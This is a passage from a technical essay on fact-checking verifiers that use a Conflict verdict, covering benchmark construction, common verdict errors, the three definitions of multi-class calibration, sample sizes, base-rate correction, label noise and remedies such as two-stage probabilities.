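The way annotators build these datasets may also remove real conflicts. For the 2025 AVeriTeC test, one annotator collected evidence and chose a verdict, and another chose a verdict from the same evidence. If they disagreed, two further annotators repeated the process, and if the second pair also disagreed, the organisers discarded the claim. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably also removes many claims with evenly balanced evidence, since one annotator can reasonably call such a claim conflicting while another calls it supported or refuted.

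Narrower labels seem workable. The people who screened Mishra and colleagues' benchmark agreed on 94.8% of the candidates when choosing among the five types. Splitting AVeriTeC's fourth class into contradictions between sources, true claims that omit important context, and compound claims with a false part would show how much of the low score is due to the verifier. One or two people could do this for the 45 claims in the Pavlíček study in a few days.

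### How the answers go wrong

The most common error in the Pavlíček tests is to answer Not enough evidence, and it isn't limited to conflicting claims. One claim is that two named men went to prison for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence describes the attack and the sentences but doesn't name the men. The small Qwen model treated the missing names as a minor gap and answered Supported, which matched the annotators' label. The larger Qwen model and Gemma answered Not enough evidence. That answer is defensible, since the prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, but a verifier this strict will rarely find enough evidence for either side of a dispute, so it will rarely be able to answer Conflict.

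In the ten-model comparison, the final verdict was Not enough evidence for 8% to 38% of the claims that annotators had labelled supported or refuted, depending on the model. Greater size didn't reduce this error within the Qwen family, where a model with 122 billion parameters made it on 28 claims and the one with 9 billion made it on 17.

Strict checking of dates can have the same effect. One claim was that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the evidence gave shares of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Pavlíček and colleagues report answers from three single judges for this claim, and all three correctly answered Refuted. All six versions of the Tribunal abstained. In one, the auditor found that the figures refuted the claim, but the program rejected the finding because the claim didn't mention a year. A verifier should match dates before it compares numbers, but it doesn't need the exact year to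 reject 24% when every available figure is less than half of that.

Debate between models can also lead to neutral verdicts that the evidence doesn't justify. Pavlíček and colleagues describe DebateCV, a system in which two models argue for and against a claim and a third moderates. Without special training, the moderator tended to choose a neutral verdict even when the evidence was decisive. This may be because a debate presents a case for each side, even when only one side has a good case. Training the moderator on artificial debates corrected the problem.

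Other systems tend to answer Right or Wrong when sources conflict. After the 2025 shared task, Akhtar and colleagues asked people to choose verdicts based on a sample of the evidence the systems had retrieved. The person and the system judged the same documents, so failed searches don't affect the comparison. The table shows what the systems had answered when the person chose Conflict.

| System's verdict | Share of cases |
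|---|---|
| Refuted | 64.7% |
| Supported | 23.5% |
| Not enough evidence | 5.9% |
| Conflict | 5.9% |

The systems answered Supported or Refuted in 88% of these cases. The percentages fit a sample of only 17, which would mean 11 answers of Refuted, four of Supported and one of each of the others. The preference for Refuted is to be expected from systems tuned on a dataset in which most claims are false, but users would see a disputed claim marked as false, with no sign that some of the evidence supports it.

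The larger models in the test of 300 claims, by contrast, mostly answered Not enough evidence. The difference probably comes more from prompts and incentives than from the models' reading ability. The shared task rewarded teams for answering Refuted, while Pavlíček and colleagues instructed the judge to treat missing or partial evidence as Not enough evidence.

The opposite mistake, answering Conflict when the evidence doesn't call for it, gets less attention because benchmarks usually report only how many conflicting claims a system recognised. In Akhtar and colleagues' sample, the percentages suggest that the systems answered Conflict about ten times and that the human reader agreed about once. In the companion study, the small Qwen model answered Conflict on a two-part claim that the annotators had labelled refuted, although it had grounds for only one side. It seems to have confused a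 mixed claim with a disputed one. It also answered Conflict on a supported claim after marking every passage as only partial support. The conflict rule caught both errors but changed the answers to Not enough evidence, which was also wrong.

A benchmark that contains only real conflicts can't show when a verifier wrongly answers Conflict, and a verifier that gave that answer every time would get full marks. The benchmark should also include pairs of documents that only appear to disagree, such as a first estimate and its revision, two versions of a laptop, or a rounded population and an exact count. The designer can then report both how often a Conflict verdict is correct and how many conflicts the verifier finds.

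## Why three verdicts are harder to calibrate than two

A verifier can recognise many conflicts and still attach misleading probabilities to its verdicts. These probabilities matter because the choice between a decisive verdict and Conflict depends on a probability threshold. A verifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often its verdicts are correct. Checking this is routine with two verdicts but harder once Conflict is added, partly because "calibrated" then has more than one meaning.

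### Three meanings of "calibrated"

If the only verdicts are Right and Wrong, the verifier needs to give only the probability of Right, since the probability of Wrong is the remainder. If it is well calibrated, 70% of the claims to which it gives a 70% chance of being right are right. In *Classifier Calibration* (2021), Silva Filho, Song and colleagues trace the idea of calibration to weather forecasting and reprint a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts that put the chance between 40% and 49%. That is 53%, which is above the forecast range, but the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so the gap could easily be chance.

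The usual calibration check sorts claims into bins by their stated probability, then compares each bin's average probability with the share of its claims that were right. The average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each bin, is the expected calibration error. An error of 0.05 means the probabilities are off by five percentage points on average.

With Conflict as a third verdict, the verifier gives three probabilities that add up to 1. Silva Filho and colleagues distinguish three definitions of calibration for this case. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives alternative names for these definitions.

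| What the definition covers | What has to be true | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| The top verdict only | When the most likely verdict has a probability of 60%, it is correct 60% of the time | Confidence, top-label |
| Each verdict separately | Of the claims with a 30% chance of Conflict, 30% are conflicts, and the same holds for Right and Wrong | Class-wise |
| The whole vector | Of the claims with exactly 40% Right, 30% Wrong and 30% Conflict, those are the shares of each | Canonical, strong, joint, full |

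The top-verdict definition comes from Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger (2017), and the per-verdict definition from Zadrozny and Elkan (2002). *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) calls calibration of the whole vector "strong" to distinguish it from the common notion, which considers only the top verdict.

The top-verdict check is the most popular and the easiest to pass. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two equally common predictions. The version below uses verdicts instead of numbered classes and has 100 claims for each prediction.

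| Probabilities the verifier gives | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Right 60%, Wrong 10%, Conflict 30% | 70 Right, 20 Wrong, 10 Conflict |
| Right 40%, Wrong 60%, Conflict 0% | 30 Right, 50 Wrong, 20 Conflict |

The verifier always gives its top verdict a probability of 60%, and that verdict is correct for 70 + 50 = 120 of the 200 claims, or 60%, so the top-verdict check finds no error. But the verifier gives Conflict a probability of 30% in the first group, where only a tenth of the claims are conflicts, and 0% in the second, where a fifth are. Anyone using these probabilities to find disputed claims would search the group that has fewer of them.

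Checking each verdict separately would catch this verifier's error, but it can miss subtler ones. In another of Vaicenavicius and colleagues' examples, again with verdicts substituted, a verifier gives Conflict 30% on two equally large groups of claims. Conflicts make up 40% of the group where it leans towards Right and 20% of the group where it leans towards Wrong. The average is 30%, so the probability of Conflict passes the check, as do those of Right and Wrong in the full example. Only checking all three probabilities together reveals that 30% is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

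Both papers describe the three definitions as equivalent when there are only two classes. This is true of the per-verdict and whole-vector definitions, but the top-verdict check can miss an error even then. Suppose a verifier calls half the claims Right and half Wrong, always with 70% confidence, and is correct on 80% of those it calls Right and 60% of those it calls Wrong. It passes the check because its accuracy across both groups is 70%. With two verdicts, checking only the probability of Right avoids this problem, but with three, checking a single number is not enough.

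How strict the definition of calibration needs to be depends on how people use the result. An editor who sees "Right, 90%" might print the claim with attribution if the other 10% is Conflict, but hold it back if the other 10% is Wrong. The top-verdict definition doesn't constrain how the verifier divides that 10%.

Probabilities that are calibrated separately can also be wrong when added together. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, point out that an image classifier may have calibrated probabilities for "cat" and for "dog" while their sum, the probability of either animal, is badly off. This can't happen with exactly three verdicts, because the sum of any two is 1 minus the third, but it can once the verifier has a fourth, Not enough evidence. For example, the verifier might give Conflict and Not enough evidence 20% each on some claims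 where the true share of each is 30%, with opposite errors on other claims making up for it. The chance that such a claim has no decisive answer would then be 60%, not the 40% the user calculates.

### How many labelled claims it takes

Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled claims. To check one probability, it can sort them into 10 bins of 100 claims. In a bin where the probability is near 50%, the observed share has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points.

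Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle with one corner for each verdict. Dividing each side into ten equal parts cuts the triangle into 100 cells. Vaicenavicius and colleagues used the same number in the finer of their two diagrams for an image classifier. The same 1,000 claims now leave only 10 per cell, and the standard error rises to about 16 points. Getting back to 5 points would take 10,000 claims. Adding Not enough evidence as a fourth verdict would require about 1,000 equally fine cells, leaving one claim per cell.

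Those figures apply to claims spread evenly over the triangle. A verifier that is usually confident puts most claims near the Right and Wrong corners, so the cells near the Conflict corner may be almost empty.

Small cells also make a well-calibrated verifier look miscalibrated. At probabilities near 50%, even a perfectly calibrated verifier shows an average gap of about 4 points in bins of 100 claims and about 12 points in cells of 10, purely by chance. Large cells can hide miscalibration, because they mix different predictions and let overestimates cancel underestimates. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore recommend a test instead of comparing calibration errors directly. The tester repeatedly draws artificial labels from the verifier's probabilities, which shows how large the error tends to be when those probabilities are correct. If the real labels give a clearly larger error, the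 verifier is miscalibrated.

Gopalan and colleagues proved that, under the whole-vector definition of calibration, the number of examples needed even to tell a perfectly calibrated predictor from a badly calibrated one grows exponentially with the number of classes. This makes the test impractical for image classifiers with thousands of classes. With three or four verdicts, it is feasible but still needs many examples. The work of checking each verdict separately grows only in proportion to the number of classes, according to *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023). A team can use the same 1,000 claims for all three verdicts, with 10 bins each, so separate checks are the realistic choice for most verifiers.

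Calibration is then hardest to check for Conflict. If 3% of claims are conflicts, 1,000 claims contain about 30. A sensible verifier will give most claims less than a 10% chance of Conflict, so most will fall in the lowest of ten bins and the other nine will share the rest. Wang (2026) shows more generally in *The Verification Tax* that checking calibration within a group that makes up 5% of the data takes 20 times as many labels as checking it overall. Wang is writing about groups of people, but the same arithmetic applies to the small group of claims that a verifier considers likely conflicts. If that group is 3% of the data, the factor is 33.

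### Recent calibration results

Most published measurements for language-model verifiers cover two outcomes, and even with two, calibration is imperfect. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) uses the share of checked statements that pass as the probability that a model's answer is correct. On 484 held-out answers, the calibration error was 0.111. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to probabilities, reduced it to 0.060.

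Asking a model how sure it is works less well than using the share of checks passed. On 958 answers that had both signals, the models' stated confidence had an error of 0.139, against 0.093 for the unscaled share. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) also found stated confidence worse calibrated than a measure that combines a model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning. But the better signals are not always available. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, could not obtain the probabilities that GPT-6 Astra assigns to its output because its API rejects the request.

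A separate calibrator can combine several signals, but fitting it can take many held-out examples. *R2VC* (2026), a fact-checking system, fits a logistic regression to seven features, including the agreement among candidate answers and the number of evidence passages. The fit uses 10,000 held-out examples, the same number required for a standard error of 5 points on the triangle.

A scoring method may have no clear way to count a third verdict. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested an agent that could answer "uncertain" on 95 claims. It used that answer six times and was correct on 87 of the other 89 claims. Its calibration error was 0.0508, compared with 0.0096 for a search system that used the same model but had to answer true or false.

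The agent's calibration error may come from how "uncertain" answers are scored. Every claim in the set is labeled true or false, so "uncertain" always counts as incorrect. If the agent is 80% confident that the evidence does not settle a claim, the calculation treats this as 80% confidence in a wrong answer. Six such answers, in bins of their own, would produce an error of 6 × 0.8 / 95, or about 0.05, which equals the agent's total calibration error. Yang also reports the Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, in which "uncertain" counts as a 50% chance that the claim is true. The two measures therefore treat "uncertain" differently, and neither tests whether the agent was justified in giving that answer.

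The sample is also too small to support four decimal places. Wang gives a formula for the smallest difference in calibration that a benchmark can reliably detect. In its simplest form, it is the cube root of (error rate / number of examples). For Yang's search system, which got 2 of 95 claims wrong, this is about 0.06, larger than either reported calibration error. The formula describes a worst case, so the difference may still be real, but it isn't good evidence against a third verdict.

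*DeepSciVerify* (2026) has labels for three verdicts, with Not enough evidence in place of Conflict. It calls GPT-4 the best calibrated of the models it tested on 565 pairs of claims and abstracts, because GPT-4 recognised similar shares of each class: 81% of supported claims, 86% of contradicted ones and 74% of those without enough information. This balance is useful, but it is not calibration in the sense used here, because a model with the same results could attach a probability of 99% to every verdict.

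### When conflicts are rare

Suppose a detector catches 80% of conflicts and raises a false alarm on 5% of other claims. How often its alarms are correct depends on the base rate, the share of claims that really are conflicts. The table shows this for 1,000 claims.

| Base rate of Conflict | Conflicts caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, as in the 2025 AVeriTeC test | 14 | 49 | 22% |
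| 3% | 24 | 49 | 33% |
| 15%, as in Pavlíček and colleagues' 300 claims | 120 | 43 | 74% |
| 30% | 240 | 35 | 87% |

A team that calibrated the detector where 30% of claims are conflicts would assign each alarm an 87% probability of being correct. If the team then used the detector where 3% of claims are conflicts, two out of three alarms would be false. A test on the original data would still show perfect calibration, because the detector hasn't changed.

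Base rates also affect two-verdict systems, but usually less. If the same detector looked for Wrong claims and their share varied between 30% and 70%, its alarms would be correct 87% to 97% of the time. Conflict is harder to calibrate because it is rare in ordinary use but common in the datasets people build to study it.

If the team knows both base rates, it can correct the probability by converting it to odds:

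new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Here the old odds of a conflict are 240 to 35, or about 6.9. The base-rate odds fall from 30/70 to 3/97, which multiplies the old odds by about 0.072 and gives new odds of 0.49, a probability of 33%. Silva Filho and colleagues describe the equivalent adjustment to a threshold. To call a claim a conflict only when a conflict is more likely than not, the threshold would have to rise from 50% to about 93% on the detector's old scale.

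The correction assumes that conflicts in ordinary use differ from those in the calibration set only in how common they are. If the calibration set contains flat contradictions between encyclopedia articles and the real claims involve studies with slightly different populations, the detector will no longer catch 80% of conflicts. The team would also have to estimate the new base rate, which requires labeled claims from ordinary use. If a random sample of 1,000 claims contained 30 conflicts, the 95% interval for the base rate would run from about 2% to 4%, and the share of alarms that are correct would range from about 25% to 40%.

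### When the verifier reads more documents

A larger search is more likely to turn up at least one dissenting document. If each document independently has a 3% chance of disagreeing with the rest, this happens in 14% of searches of 5 documents and 46% of searches of 20.

Suppose that 3% of claims are real conflicts, that every real conflict produces a dissenting document, and that other claims produce one only by chance. If a dissenting document appears, the probability of a real conflict is 18% with 5 documents but 6% with 20. A verifier calibrated on 5 documents would therefore overestimate the probability of conflict threefold when given 20. With only Right and Wrong, a single dissenting document among 20 hardly changes the verdict, so the number of documents affects calibration less.

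Counting dissenters differently does not solve the problem.

| Rule for suspecting a conflict | Chance alone, 5 documents | Chance alone, 20 documents |
|---|---|---|
| At least one dissenter | 14% | 46% |
| At least two dissenters | 0.8% | 12% |
| At least a fifth of the documents dissent | 14% | 0.3% |
| At least one dissenter, after filtering | 1% | 4% |

The last row assumes that the earlier checks on definitions, dates, rounding, copying and credibility reduce the chance of an irrelevant or unreliable dissent from 3% to 0.2% per document. This filtering brings the results for the two budgets much closer together, but some difference remains. A team should therefore recalibrate after changing the budget, or give the calibrator the number of documents as an input, as *R2VC* does with its evidence passages.

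The choice of search engine can matter as much as the number of results. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one base model with five methods meant to make its answers more accurate. Changing the evidence source or the model that judged the answers shifted the scores more than any of the five methods did. The scores measure the accuracy of long answers, not the calibration of verdicts, but a verifier depends on the same two components, so a calibration result applies to the verifier together with its search tool and budget.

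### Unstable labels

Calibration compares probabilities with labels, so an error in the labels looks like an error in the verifier. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets for such errors. Each example has a document, a statement, and a label for whether the document supports the statement.

Four language models checked every example. Where a model disagreed with the label, three more language models judged whether its reasoning was complete, coherent and faithful. Examples that passed all three went to people, who inspected 344. They found that 117 had the wrong label (6.7% of all examples) and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%). In the other 68, the model was wrong.

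Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the nine verifiers that Seo and colleagues compared. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second place to fifth. Its macro-F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4. The corrections may slightly favour models that reason like the four that flagged the examples, although the ranking excludes those four. There are probably more bad labels than were found, since nobody inspected the examples whose labels all four models agreed with.

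An error rate of 6.7% is large compared with the calibration errors above. If a verifier is 99% sure of its verdicts and correct 99% of the time, random mistakes in 6.7% of two-way labels would make it appear correct only about 92% of the time, and so overconfident by almost 7 points.

Labeling errors distort a verifier's measured performance more on a rare class than on a common one. Suppose annotators correctly label all 30 conflicts among 1,000 claims but also label 2% of the other 970 as Conflict. About 19 of the 49 Conflict labels would then be wrong. A perfect verifier would appear to miss two in five conflicts, even though 98% of all labels are correct.

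People disagree about these labels. Two annotators assessed each of the 344 examples in the study by Seo and colleagues, and they agreed on 52.4% in the first round. The procedure had selected the most contentious fifth of the data, so this rate is not typical, but it is still striking for a task with only two underlying labels and one document to read.

Merging labels can raise raw agreement but never lower it, since two people who chose the same label will still match after the merge. However, the people who screened Mishra and colleagues' questions rarely disagreed, even with five types to choose from, so clear definitions can matter more than having fewer labels.

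Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two specialists can overlook the same error. Huang and colleagues distrust agreement as a measure of correctness for this reason. They tested specialists with doctoral-level training by hiding claims with known answers among the sentences the specialists checked for DeepFact. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Answering "unsupported" every time would have scored about 84%, because 120 of the 143 claims in the test set contained a deliberately inserted error. The specialists' accuracy reached 90.9% after three more rounds in which they reviewed verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable verifiers. The test doesn't measure how well specialists identify Conflict, because each hidden claim was either supported or deliberately falsified.

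Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues offer the most direct comparison of label schemes in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*. They collected 17,856 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a scale of truthfulness, and merged the ratings into five, three and two classes. The table shows the accuracy of their best model, Llama 3.3 70B, with web evidence.

| Labels | Accuracy | Guessing in proportion to each class | Share of the possible improvement over guessing |
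|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 73.4% | 50.1% | 47% |
| Three | 58.9% | 37.1% | 35% |
| Five | 40.5% | 21.3% | 24% |

Accuracy drops partly because a random guess is less likely to be right when there are more labels. The last column corrects for this and still falls by half. The middle label, "half true", seems to be the main difficulty in the three-way version. The model's average F1 was 0.550 when every class counted equally and 0.601 when classes were weighted by size. If "mostly true" and "mostly false" had the same F1, their score would be about 0.68 and the score for "half true" would be about 0.30.

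These results concern degrees of truth, not whether sources conflict. Lower accuracy can also come with good calibration, since a model that is right 40% of the time and gives 40% as its probability is perfectly calibrated. But a model that can rarely identify the middle label will give many intermediate probabilities, and these take the most labelled claims to check.

### Remedies

**Two questions in sequence.** The verifier can first estimate *q*, the probability that credible sources disagree and nothing resolves the disagreement. It then estimates *r*, the probability that the claim is right if there is no such conflict. The three probabilities follow:

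- Conflict: *q*
- Right: (1 − *q*) × *r*
- Wrong: (1 − *q*) × (1 − *r*)

If *q* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.8, the result is 10% Conflict, 72% Right and 18% Wrong. A team can check each question with 10 bins, so it needs 20 bins instead of 100 cells. The probabilities also add up to 1 automatically. The outputs of separate calibrators for Right, Wrong and Conflict would need rescaling, which Silva Filho and colleagues warn can undo the calibration.

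Passing both checks does not guarantee that the whole vector is calibrated. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) explains that whole-vector calibration cannot be reduced to separate yes/no checks, because all the probabilities have to be correct at once. For example, the verifier might give *r* = 0.8 to many claims. Five-sixths of them have a low *q* and are right 85% of the time, and the rest have a high *q* and are right only 55% of the time. The average is 80%, so the verifier passes the check of *r*, yet it is badly overconfident on the claims where sources seem to disagree. Checking *r* separately for claims with a high *q* would reveal this, if there are enough of them.

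The verifier should also keep both probabilities until it gives its verdict. If it turns the first into a firm yes or no, an early mistake decides the verdict, which is the problem Khatri and colleagues found with chains of questions.

Conflict can have its own threshold, based on how bad each mistake is. If missing a conflict is four times as bad as reporting a false one, the verifier should answer Conflict whenever the probability of a conflict exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. *R2VC* uses two thresholds, one for the strength of the verification and another for the calibrated probability, and withholds its verdict if either value is too low. This guards against weak evidence but doesn't distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence.

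Thresholds need calibrated probabilities, and choosing them on a small sample makes results look better than they are. Do Rosario and Atef built a system that passes a cheap model's less confident verdicts to GPT-6 Astra. Its balanced accuracy was 75.8% when they chose the threshold on the same 495 claims used for scoring, and 74.1% when they chose it on one part of the data and scored another. A Conflict threshold based on 30 examples would be at greater risk of producing inflated results.

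**Enriched samples.** A team can collect extra conflicts for calibration and then correct for the base rate. Increasing the number of conflicts from 30 to 300 reduces the standard error of the share the detector catches from about 7 percentage points to about 2. The correction multiplies each verdict's probability by that verdict's share in ordinary use, divides it by the verdict's share in the sample, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

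| | Right | Wrong | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the enriched sample | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Share in ordinary use | 60% | 37% | 3% |
| Verifier's probability before the correction | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Probability after the correction | 76% | 16% | 9% |

Reweighting changes the most likely verdict from Conflict to Right, so leaving it out would be a serious mistake. But it cannot make up for an unrepresentative collection. The extra conflicts should come from the same kinds of claims and searches that the verifier will handle in use, and finding them means searching through many claims that aren't conflicts.

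A dataset can use soft labels, which record how annotators voted on each claim, instead of a single label. If three of five annotators choose Conflict and two choose Right, the label is 60% Conflict and 40% Right. The Brier score and similar measures are best when the verifier's probabilities match those shares, so overstating confidence doesn't improve the score.

Soft labels preserve disagreement that a majority vote would erase, but they measure disagreement among annotators, not among documents. Annotators may disagree about one badly written sentence even when there is no second source. With five votes per claim, a soft label can change only in steps of 20 percentage points, and labeling costs five times as much as with one vote. For a fixed budget, it may be better to have two people label each claim, cover more claims, and require every Conflict label to cite the opposing documents.

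### The case for two verdicts

All this is a reasonable argument for keeping to two verdicts. They need fewer labels, and many applications only have to decide whether to show a statement or hold it back. Do Rosario and Atef describe the required answer as a single bit. Seo and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both merge three labels into two for scoring. In Yang's test, the system that had to answer true or false was correct on 97.9% of all claims, while the more cautious agent was correct on 97.8% of the claims it chose to answer.

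Merging the labels moves disputed claims into one of the remaining classes without settling the disagreement. In the two-label version of the PolitiFact data, 3,534 of the 9,412 claims labelled "mostly true" are claims PolitiFact rated half true. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated on that label, readers may not be able to tell from its output whether a claim was rated half true. The contradicted "supported" claims in FEVEROUS have a similar problem, because the label reflects only one of the two articles.

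If annotators label half of a set of evenly disputed claims Right and half Wrong, a verifier that gives each claim a 50% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated. But the reader can't tell whether the 50% reflects evenly divided evidence or no evidence, and a calibration test would not reveal this problem.

Even without conflicts, an average can hide an important difference. The two models that Do Rosario and Atef compared had nearly equal balanced accuracy, 73.3% and 73.8%, but the cheaper model approved 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra approved 28. Someone who uses a verifier to catch false statements would care more about those counts than about the average.

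Two verdicts are enough if the application treats disputed and false claims the same way, as a moderation tool that holds back everything unsupported might. If readers will see the verdict, the verifier can keep Right and Wrong as its calibrated output and report *q* separately, with the opposing documents. A team with only 30 labelled conflicts could present *q* as "low", "moderate" or "high", and give the number of labelled claims behind each level.
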